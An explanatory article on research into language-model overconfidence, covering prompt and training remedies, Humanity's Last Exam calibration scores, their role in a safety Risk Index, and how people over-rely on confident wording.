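When a model answers a question, its answer appears in the assistant's turn of the conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether this position affects confidence by placing identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asking the model how confident it was in them. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The first column of figures uses the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was right. The last uses a scale of words from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers.

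| Models and test | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Six open models, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open models, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is the largest of these averages. On MMLU, the increase in individual models' stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

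Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would have produced the opposite result, with more confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right, which would be reasonable if the model had chosen it. But in the main MMLU test, the researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's turn, including options the model would have rejected, and confidence still rose. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the answer's position may not account for the whole effect.

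Confidence can also rise because a claim appears in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. In their example, a model with no information about a person gives 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. To test for this, they had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one at a time. Its total confidence across the candidates tended to be higher on questions it had answered wrongly. Suggestibility may therefore raise confidence most where the model has the least information, which would help explain why confidence falls too little on hard questions.

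### Components that raise stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence*, from April 2026, looked for the source of overconfidence inside two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then gave a confidence score from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the right one and asked for the score again. They measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30) just before it produced its score.

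In many cases, inserting the right answer sharply reduced the preference for high numbers. The researchers used these cases to trace which connections inside the model produced the preference. Removing about 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of it. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and largely the same ones mattered on all three sets of questions.

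In a further test, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with other answers. Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. They tried "politician", which is right, "priest", which is plausible but wrong, and "board game", which makes no sense. Across the questions tested, all three kinds of replacement reduced the preference for high numbers by similar amounts. The components therefore seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model originally gave, and hardly at all to whether it is right. The replacements also appeared in the assistant's turn, so appearing there is not enough to give an answer the model's full confidence. However, these were selected cases. For some other wrong answers, inserting the right answer raised confidence, through a different set of components.

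The researchers then changed the activity of the ten most important components while the model produced its score. One method replaced that activity with its average across the runs where the answer had been substituted. The other, steering, subtracted part of the average difference between the original and substituted runs. The table compares the expected calibration error of both methods with that of Platt scaling, which learns a fixed correction from answers already marked right or wrong.

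| Model and questions | Before | Activity replaced | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 | not reported |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 | not reported |

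Changing ten components greatly reduced the error on PopQA and NQOpen, two sets of open factual questions, but reduced it less on MMLU. This is good evidence that the components help cause the excess confidence. Steering was a worse practical remedy than Platt scaling in all four comparisons, even though the steering column shows results for the best of several strengths tried on the same questions.

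The paper does not report AUROC, but its Brier scores suggest that the strongest interventions discarded useful information. On PopQA, replacing the activity of Llama's components gave a calibration error of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161. Moderate steering gave a larger calibration error, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The answers were the same in both cases, so the better Brier score most likely came from better discrimination.

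A second study suggests that some models are worse at expressing doubt in numbers than in words. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil hidden in one of three boxes. In 300 of them, the clues left the answer open. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these when it answered in ordinary words and in 27% when it could reply "I don't know". When it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of them.

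Mazzaccara and colleagues found that the model expressed certainty by default. Its expressions of doubt depended on a small set of internal features (recurring patterns of activity) that overrode this default. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 errors in words and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 numerical errors. The model gave the score of 5 an average probability of 95% on those numerical errors, which was too high for the features to overcome. *Wired for Overconfidence* did change numerical scores, perhaps because it searched for the components that affect numbers directly. A remedy that makes a model's language more cautious may therefore leave its overconfidence gap almost unchanged.

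### Prompts that lower confidence overall

A remedy can correct the overall level of confidence, the ranking of answers by confidence, or both. Subtracting a fixed amount from every percentage corrects only the level, and some prompt changes do much the same.

One such remedy, based on the finding about a model's own text, is to put the model's answer in a user's message and have the model judge it there. On MMLU, this reduced the calibration error of stated percentages by an average of 0.179 for the six open models and by 0.087 for GPT-5.2. The open models' mean confidence fell by 18.1 points, almost exactly as much as their calibration error, which is what a general lowering of confidence would produce. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* does not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the ranking of answers by confidence improved.

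Xu and colleagues showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, then had it answer them in a separate prompt. The table shows results for GPT-4o on 100 questions from each of two sets, with gaps calculated from the reported averages.

| Questions and prompt | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: answer and confidence together | 87 | 31 | +56 |
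| SimpleQA: ten answers, then an estimated total | 78 | 36 | +42 |
| SimpleQA: estimate and answers in separate prompts | 25 | 36 | −11 |
| NQOpen: answer and confidence together | 77.2 | 74 | +3.2 |
| NQOpen: ten answers, then an estimated total | 78 | 74 | +4 |
| NQOpen: estimate and answers in separate prompts | 75 | 74 | +1 |

The second and third rows are the fairest to compare, because in both the model estimated a total out of ten. Separating the tasks turned considerable overconfidence into moderate underconfidence. The paper gives a calibration error of 6 points for the third row, which must be a mistake, because the error cannot be smaller than the size of the gap.

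On multiple-choice questions, the method helped most when the questions were hard. GPT-4o's calibration error on expert chemistry fell from 48.5 to 16.1 points. On college biology, which the models found easy, the error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points for Llama 3 70B and from 4.2 to 17.1 for Claude 3 Sonnet. These two models' estimates changed little with difficulty, so when the method lowered them, it reduced overconfidence on hard questions but created underconfidence on easy ones. GPT-4o's estimates followed difficulty more closely than before. Xu and colleagues do not report AUROC, and a single total for ten questions does not indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong.

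The method also moves the estimate from after the answer to before it, so part of the change may come from timing, and another part may come from wording alone. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models about the same fixed answers using prompts with equivalent meanings. Rewording the prompt changed stated confidence by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average and changed 4% to 9% of the decisions based on an 80% threshold. The method's shift on SimpleQA is far larger than this wording effect, but its shift on NQOpen is not.

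Lowering a model's confidence helps only if the model is overconfident, which can no longer be assumed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested models on finding the answer written by a teenager. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident by 10 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 1, but Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27. A prompt that lowered Claude Fable 5's confidence by 18 points would leave it underconfident by 45.

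### Adding wrong alternatives

People become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tried a similar approach with nine models by listing the right answer alongside three plausible wrong ones. Without the list, one leading model said with 93% confidence that Geoffrey Hinton won the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award, which went to Michio Sugeno. Across all of SimpleQA, the list reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.450 to 0.037.

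Most of this improvement came from making the questions easier. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% because it now had to recognise the right answer instead of recalling it. Chhikara reports only calibration error, not the gap itself, but if GPT-4o's mean confidence had not changed, the rise in accuracy alone would have reduced its gap by 38 points, close to the 41-point fall in calibration error. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4o was already right 90% of the time, its calibration error rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. The method also requires someone to put the right answer in the list, so it cannot check answers to unsolved questions.

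Wang and Stengel-Eskin avoid this problem by having the model produce the alternatives itself. The model rates its confidence in its answer and in each alternative separately, and a program divides the confidence in the answer by the total, as Michael and colleagues did with multiple-choice options. A second model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or do not contradict the answer. If the total is below 100%, the program keeps the original confidence. The full method then averages the result with the agreement among repeated answers.

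This correction differs from question to question, so it can change how answers rank by confidence as well as the overall level of confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested it on about 1,000 SimpleQA questions and reported calibration error and AUROC, but not the overconfidence gap.

| Signal of confidence | GPT-4.1: error | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: error | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
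| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is right | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Several guesses, with a percentage for each | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Word probability of the answer | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Full method, using only the model's text | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| Full method, using word probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

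With access to word probabilities, the method improved both level and ranking compared with the first row. With only text, it improved GPT-4.1's calibration, but AUROC was lower than with either of the simpler prompts and much lower than with agreement alone. For Gemini, the text-only method improved both level and ranking, although agreement alone still ranked the answers better.

Adding agreement between repeated answers to stated confidence doesn't always help. Meyer and colleagues tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Directly stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers, and combining the two signals brought no reliable benefit. These AUROCs are uncertain because the models made only nine and eight mistakes. Six of those 17 mistakes had unanimous support from the repeated answers, so no method based on agreement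 could have detected them.

### Training models to estimate their own accuracy

Training can in principle correct both the level and the ranking of stated confidence, but the result depends heavily on the choice of examples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a preregistered attempt to train Gemma 3 4B, the small Google model that gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its trivia answers. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. The number of correct answers set the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

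The original plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that it would not learn mistakes. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets. The model learned to state high confidence even more often, for 98.4% of its answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the rules set in advance, the project should have stopped there.

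An unplanned second attempt used all 2,000 questions, including those the model usually got wrong. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control copy trained with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions had an AUROC of 0.501, no better than guessing. The model therefore learned something from the real targets about which answers were right.

The study does not report the gap, but it can be estimated from the other figures. Before training, the gap must have been close to its ceiling of 43 points. After the second attempt, the model stated 5% confidence for about half of its answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for the other half, of which 77.1% were right. Mean confidence and accuracy were both about 50%, so the gap was close to zero. The expected calibration error was still about 18 points, because the model was underconfident in the first half and overconfident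 in the second. A fixed correction could remove that error but not restore the 7.5 points of accuracy the model lost in training.

The trained model also did better on MMLU, which was not part of its training. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. A 23-point gain in accuracy after training on trivia is surprising, and a change in reply format may explain some of it. According to the study, this result needs replication.

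In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined what such training teaches. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. For each question, the target was the probability that the model gave to the right option. On topics that did not appear in the training, the average correlation between the models' stated confidence and this probability rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

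For the second figure, however, the researchers used a probe, a small added component that reads the trained estimate from the model's internal activity, instead of stated percentages. The trained versions could no longer answer questions. The correlations also use the probability of the right answer instead of whether the answer was right or wrong, so they are not comparable with the values of *r* in most other studies. The paper reports neither the gap nor AUROC.

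The researchers then compared the trained estimates with each model's consistency, which measures how much the model concentrates its probability on one option. Consistency ranges from 0, when all the options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its consistency is 0.88 but its chance of answering correctly is 1%, so an estimate based on consistency would be badly overconfident.

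Models trained on arithmetic gave estimates that followed accuracy more closely than consistency on arithmetic tests, where the questions closely resembled the training questions. When Yax and colleagues tested the same models on science and medicine, the estimates followed consistency more closely. Models trained on science or medicine gave estimates that followed consistency on every test set, including new topics within their own subject. Across individual questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more the estimate reflected consistency instead of accuracy.

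Consistency is still useful, because models are often right when they keep choosing the same answer. But models can also repeat a wrong answer, and these mistakes contribute most to overconfidence. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B gave high estimates of its chance of success on many new questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option. Its estimates never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, although its true chance was often close to zero.

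## Humanity's Last Exam and the use of overconfidence in a safety index

In November 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, began ranking leading models on a Risk Index. One of the index's six tests compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. A developer could therefore improve a model's safety ranking by training it to state lower percentages, even if its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

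### How the exam works

The Center built the exam with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Their paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that models already scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, which left little room to measure further progress.

Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes how the organisers chose the questions. Nearly 1,000 experts, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, submitted questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models. They kept open-answer questions only if the models got them wrong, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees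 cut these to 2,700 public questions and a private set. The organisers later removed faulty questions and ones that models could easily answer with a web search, then added some replacements. The final set has 2,500 questions, about a quarter of them multiple choice.

More than four in five submissions failed the first filter, so the models of the time were bound to score badly on the remaining questions. The hard–easy effect also made them likely to look very overconfident.

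Humanity's Last Exam prompts each model for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, so it measures the confidence a model states after answering. An OpenAI model, o3-mini, extracts the answer and compares it with the reference answer. Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy but also publishes each one's root-mean-square calibration error.

When the exam first appeared, models typically got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. In August 2025, the most accurate model on an earlier version of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, got 25.3% right, and 28 of the 33 models listed had errors of 70 points or more. The current leader gets 54.8% right and has an error of 39 points.

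In September 2026 the Center released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an updated copy of the exam in which harder questions from the private set replace some of the easy ones. An unchanged model would probably have lower accuracy on this version, and so a larger gap, which complicates comparisons over time. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, which would exaggerate the models' overconfidence. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* mentions doubts raised by FutureHouse, a research organisation.

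### The Risk Index

The Risk Index belongs to the Center's AI Dashboard, which also ranks models by their capabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists the six tests in the index at its launch:

- **Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set):** how useful a model is for biology questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes.
- **Agent Red Teaming:** how well a model withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.
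- **Humanity's Last Exam – Miscalibration:** how far stated confidence differs from accuracy.
- **MASK:** how easily pressure leads a model to give deliberately false answers.
- **Machiavelli:** whether a model plans, exploits or deceives in text-based scenarios.
- **TextQuests Harm:** how likely a model is to take intentionally harmful actions in text-based adventure games.

The index averages the six scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score at launch, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro led the capability rankings but came ninth on risk.

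If the calibration error enters the average unchanged, each point of error changes the index by a sixth of a point. Two models with errors of 20 and 51 would then differ by about 5 index points from calibration error alone, a large difference when the best score is 33.6.

The Center for AI Safety describes the miscalibration test as a measure of overconfidence, but an equally underconfident model would have just as large an error. This mattered little when every leading model was highly overconfident on the exam, but it matters more now that some models state much lower confidence. Claude Fable 5, for example, was underconfident by 27 points when asked to identify a teenager's writing.

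Accuracy on the exam also counts in the dashboard's Text Capabilities Index, so the same answers can affect both a model's capability score and its risk score. For an overconfident model, extra right answers usually improve both. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a forecasting question about the exam, takes its results from the Text Capabilities Index's column.

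Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, classifies these results differently, treating the exam purely as a measure of ability. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 of the exam's questions, and ignores confidence. The index gives a further 5% to avoiding hallucination on a separate set of factual questions, where declining to answer scores better than answering wrongly. The company therefore counts a failing closely related to overconfidence as a lack of intelligence. Its separate safety index, launched on 1 December 2026, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, according to its *Toward a safer future* (2026).

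### Why o3 had a lower error

In April 2025 OpenAI's new model o3 had a calibration error of 34 on the exam, far below the 83 of its predecessor, o1. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) used the exam's usual prompt to investigate whether o3 was really better calibrated. The table adds the overconfidence gap to their results.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean stated confidence (%) | Gap (points) | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
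|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | +34.7 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | +58.9 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4 | 96 | +82.6 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | +85.0 | 83 | 45 |

From o1 to o3, the gap shrank by 50.3 points. Higher accuracy accounts for 12.3 of these and lower confidence for the other 38.

For the last column, Han and colleagues kept each model's answers but replaced its stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100. Three of the models did far worse than the random numbers. o3 did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

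Random numbers do well here because they average 50%. For a model that gets 8% of the questions right, 50% is much too high but far closer than 93%. Any change that lowers average confidence towards accuracy reduces the error, whether or not the wrong answers get the lower percentages. If o3 had stated 55% for every question, its error would have been about 35. If it had stated 20% every time, its error would have been about 4, which is typical of chance variation in groups of 100 answers. It would then have beaten every model on the leaderboard without indicating which answers were right.

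o3's percentages were spread almost evenly across the scale, while o1 stated high confidence for most answers. On the calibration plot, Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy. This suggests weak discrimination, although an AUROC would have been a more direct test.

They then used GSM8k, a set of mathematics problems that were easy for all the models, to check whether o3 was simply less confident about everything.

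| Questions and prompt | o3's accuracy (%) | Mean stated confidence (%) | Gap (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, usual prompt | 20.3 | 55 | +34.7 | 34 |
| GSM8k, usual prompt | 96.7 | 84 | −12.7 | 24 |
| GSM8k, prompt requesting reasons for the confidence score | 96.9 | 90 | −6.9 | 9 |

o3 was underconfident on GSM8k, as Michael and colleagues later found on three other easy sets of questions. Its predecessors stated 100% on almost every problem and had errors of only 4, so o3 looked much better calibrated than o1 on the hard test and much worse on the easy one. A general tendency to state lower percentages would produce both results.

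o3's confidence did respond to difficulty, however. Its mean fell by 29 points between GSM8k and the exam, compared with 7 points for o1. Accuracy fell by 76 points for o3 and 88 for o1, so neither model adjusted nearly enough, but o3 adjusted more. Part of its improvement was therefore probably real.

The third row of the table comes from a small change to the prompt. The researchers could see no pattern in which problems received low confidence, so they asked the models to explain their confidence scores. o3 did not provide the explanations, but its confidence scores below 50% disappeared and its error fell from 24 to 9, while its accuracy hardly changed. The researchers did not report the same experiment on the harder exam, so the effect of wording on the leaderboard's errors is unknown. A 15-point change there would move the Risk Index by 2.5 points.

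### Published errors that are smaller than the gap

A root-mean-square calibration error cannot be smaller than the size of the overconfidence gap, yet all four published errors on the exam are smaller. Rounding could explain the discrepancy for o3, but the other three errors are too far below the gap for rounding to explain.

The likely reason is a fault in the scoring code. Scale Labs uses a program by Hendrycks and colleagues from 2022 with its default settings. A public software library contains a calibration function that credits Hendrycks's code, and pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* shows how it works:

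1. It sorts the answers from lowest to highest confidence.
2. It divides them into groups of 100 and adds any left over to the last group.
3. It calculates the root-mean-square error over the groups.

The third step stops one group too early, so the total leaves out the last group, which holds the 100 to 199 most confident answers. The function still counts those answers when it calculates the other groups' shares. On a test with 2,500 questions, the omitted group holds 4% to 8% of the answers.

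Suppose o1 was overconfident by 85 points in every group. Leaving out 4% of the answers would reduce its error to 85 × √0.96, or about 83, which matches the published figure. Leaving out 8% would reduce it to about 82.

The random numbers provide a second check, because their error is easy to calculate. If confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with being right, then for a model with accuracy *a*:

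error² = 1/12 + (1/2 − *a*)²

The first term is the variance of the random numbers, and the second is the square of their gap. The table compares this formula with the published errors and with the version of the formula that applies when the code omits the most confident 4% to 8% of answers.

| Model | All answers counted | Most confident 4–8% omitted | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41 | 35–38 | 36 |
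| o4-mini | 43 | 37–40 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 47 | 40–43 | 42 |
| o1 | 51 | 44–48 | 45 |

All four published figures are too low to come from a calculation that counts every answer, but they are consistent with one that omits the last group. This is strong evidence that the exam's scores contained the same fault in April 2025, even though the function comes from another library's copy of the code.

For most models, the fault lowers the error by only a few points. But the omitted answers have the highest stated confidence, so mistakes in them are the most likely to mislead someone. A model could be badly wrong on its 100 most confident answers without affecting its score. The fault matters less for a model that states 100% hundreds of times, because many similar answers remain in the other groups.

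### How much of the score reflects capability

Suppose a model always states 95% confidence. If its accuracy on the exam rises from 10% to 60%, its gap falls from 85 points to 35, and its score on the Risk Index improves by about 8 points. The improvement comes entirely from the higher accuracy, because the model's stated confidence has not changed.

The leaderboard suggests that something similar has happened across models. Scale Labs gives both an accuracy and a calibration error for 53 models. The correlation between the two is −0.83, so accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in the error. The straight line that best fits the data is very nearly:

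calibration error = 84 − accuracy

This is the error models would have if every model always stated 84% confidence. Real models vary considerably around the line, but on average the error has fallen by one point for each one-point rise in accuracy. The more accurate models also tend to be newer, so better training in stating confidence could have contributed to the fall. The figures cannot separate this effect from that of higher accuracy.

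The table gives some of the leaderboard's results, with the models' names taken from Wikipedia's article.

| Model | Developer | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google DeepMind | 46.4 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 44.3 | 38 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 40.6 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 36.2 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 24.4 | 67 |
| GLM 4.5 | Z.ai | 8.3 | 79 |
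| Nova Pro | Amazon | 4.4 | 80 |

Nova Pro's error is 29 points higher than Gemini's, but this doesn't mean that Gemini is more cautious. A model with Gemini's accuracy that stated 98% confidence on every question would have an error of about 51 points.

Ren and colleagues (2024) named the general problem in *Safetywashing*, warning that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the benchmarks closely followed capability. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, directs the Center for AI Safety, so the organisation behind the Risk Index knows this objection well.

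*Safetywashing* also supports the Center's choice, because it reports that root-mean-square calibration error correlated much less with capability than the Brier score did. This makes sense in principle, since even a weak model can be calibrated if it states low confidence. But calibration error stays separate from capability only if models lower their confidence when they are likely to be wrong. Most models have not done so on Humanity's Last Exam, so the error has followed accuracy closely.

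The relationship is weaker among the best models. For the 11 with an accuracy above 30% and a published error, the correlation is only −0.40, which could be due to chance with so few models. Two of them have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51, a difference that capability cannot explain. Because the score doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, the first model would get the same error by always stating about 67% confidence or always stating about 26%.

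The newest models make this kind of comparison easier. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported accuracies on the exam of 46.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 45.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these accuracies are so close, a large difference between the two models' calibration errors would have to come mostly from how they state confidence. However, calibration error is not always available. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error.

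### Is overconfidence on an exam a safety risk?

Counting the exam's calibration error as a risk makes sense if confident mistakes can do harm, if confidence on these questions reflects how a model behaves elsewhere, and if a lower score means less danger.

Confident mistakes can do harm because they give users no warning. But few people ask questions like those on the exam, and models do not normally attach a percentage to their answers. The risk in ordinary use comes from a broader tendency to sound sure or act without checking, so the exam is useful as a safety measure only if it reveals that tendency.

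The four OpenAI models tested by Han and colleagues ranked in much the same order on the exam and on easy mathematics, with o3 the least confident, then o4-mini, then the two older models. This suggests that each model has a fairly stable tendency to state higher or lower percentages. However, o3 was overconfident by 35 points on the exam and underconfident by 13 on easy mathematics, so the exam result alone would have led to the wrong prediction. An index that used questions at several levels of difficulty would be much more informative, and it would also penalise a model that was cautious about everything.

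The objection about capability affects how to interpret a lower score, but defenders of the index can reply that users have reason to care about mistakes whatever their cause. Someone who relies on a model that always states 95% confidence will be wrong nine times in ten if its accuracy is 10%, but four times in ten if its accuracy is 60%. On the same questions, the more accurate model is less dangerous. A safety measure can depend partly on capability, just as a car's safety rating can depend partly on how well its brakes work.

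This reply is right about a fixed set of questions. Outside the exam, people give more capable models harder and more important work and check it less, so the number of confident mistakes that matter could stay the same or grow while the exam score improves. The index is also meant to give readers information that the capability rankings don't, and those rankings already reflect a rise in accuracy.

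A second reply is that most benchmarks ignore stated confidence, so an index that penalises miscalibration gives developers a reason to work on it. This is probably the best argument for including it, though the incentive is useful only to the extent that the score rewards the right changes. At present, the easiest way for a developer to respond would be to lower every percentage. That would help anyone who takes the percentages at face value on hard questions, but it would make the model less useful on easy ones.

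Averaging the scores with equal weights raises a different problem, because a 30-point fall in calibration error cancels out a 30-point rise in the score for jailbreaks or deliberate lying. Nothing in the tests makes these changes equivalent. Being too sure of an answer in classics or topology is different from helping with a dangerous experiment, and the average doesn't show which of the two caused a poor ranking. Readers who care about a particular risk need to see the six scores separately.

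The Center could publish a better measure from data the exam already collects: mean confidence on right answers and mean confidence on wrong ones. For the model that always states 95%, both figures would be 95% at any accuracy, so a rise in accuracy would not be mistaken for better reporting of uncertainty. If a developer lowered every stated confidence by 30 percentage points, both figures would fall by 30 points, and the unchanged gap between them would show that the model's confidence distinguished its mistakes no better than before.

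## When people rely on a model's confidence

The argument that overconfidence harms users depends on how people react to it. They check a model's answers less when it sounds sure. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong and users accept 70% of its answers, right or wrong, without checking. They will accept about 14 mistakes. If the model hedged its wrong answers and users then accepted only 30% of those, they would accept 6. The model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how people respond to the wording.

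The argument fails if people ignore a model's tone, or if they accept its answers however unsure it sounds. Experiments have tested both possibilities.

### Confident wording in five languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how often confident wording accompanies wrong answers and how people react to it. The researchers gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models about 7,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten sample answers, five with a confident phrase and five with an uncertain one, so that the models would add similar phrases to their own answers. The researchers classed the models' phrases as weak ("I think"), moderate ("It is most likely") or strong ("I am 100% sure it is"), using human ratings for GPT-4o and a classifier trained on those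 ratings for Llama.

In this study, the overconfidence rate is the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. Across the languages, it was 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for the Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 49% for the one with 8 billion. This measure doesn't require models to state their confidence as a percentage, but it depends heavily on accuracy, as a comparison with each model's overall error rate shows.

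| Language | GPT-4o: strongly worded answers wrong (%) | GPT-4o: all answers wrong (%) | Llama 8B: strongly worded answers wrong (%) | Llama 8B: all answers wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3 | 19.0 | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| French | 16.0 | 23.7 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| German | 15.4 | 22.2 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Japanese | 14.9 | 22.9 | 69.6 | 68.7 |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were somewhat more reliable than its answers in general. The small Llama model's were not, so users could infer almost nothing about its accuracy from its confident phrasing. Its overconfidence rate therefore measured only how often it was wrong.

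The overall Llama figures also look too low. The small model's rates in the table average 62%, and even if its rate in Mandarin were zero, the simple average across the five languages would be slightly above 49%. Either the overall figures give English much more weight than the other languages or they contain a mistake.

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and tested them in both that language and English. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the opening words of a model's reply. They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on replies with strongly worded openings 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese, and less often on replies with hedged openings.

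The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of wording, because participants never saw the answers and had little else to judge by. A reliance rate of 65% also isn't necessarily too high. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, so someone who looked up a third of them would often waste effort. But 70% of the small Llama model's strongly worded Japanese answers were wrong, so someone who relied on 79% of them would be relying mostly on wrong answers. Participants had no way to tell which kind of model they were using.

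Hedging also meant different things in different languages. GPT-4o used weak phrases in 59% of its Japanese answers but in only about 4% of its English ones. The same bilingual people relied more on every kind of phrase in Japanese than in English, even though the more frequent hedging should have made Japanese speakers more careful. A developer who tuned a model's hedges on English speakers could therefore misjudge their effect on speakers of other languages.

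Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely express confidence in words unless a prompt asks for it, and that people rely on plain statements ("The answer is…") even more than on strongly worded ones. A model can therefore discourage people from checking its answer by leaving out any sign of doubt, even if it never claims to be certain.

### The effect of having any answer at all

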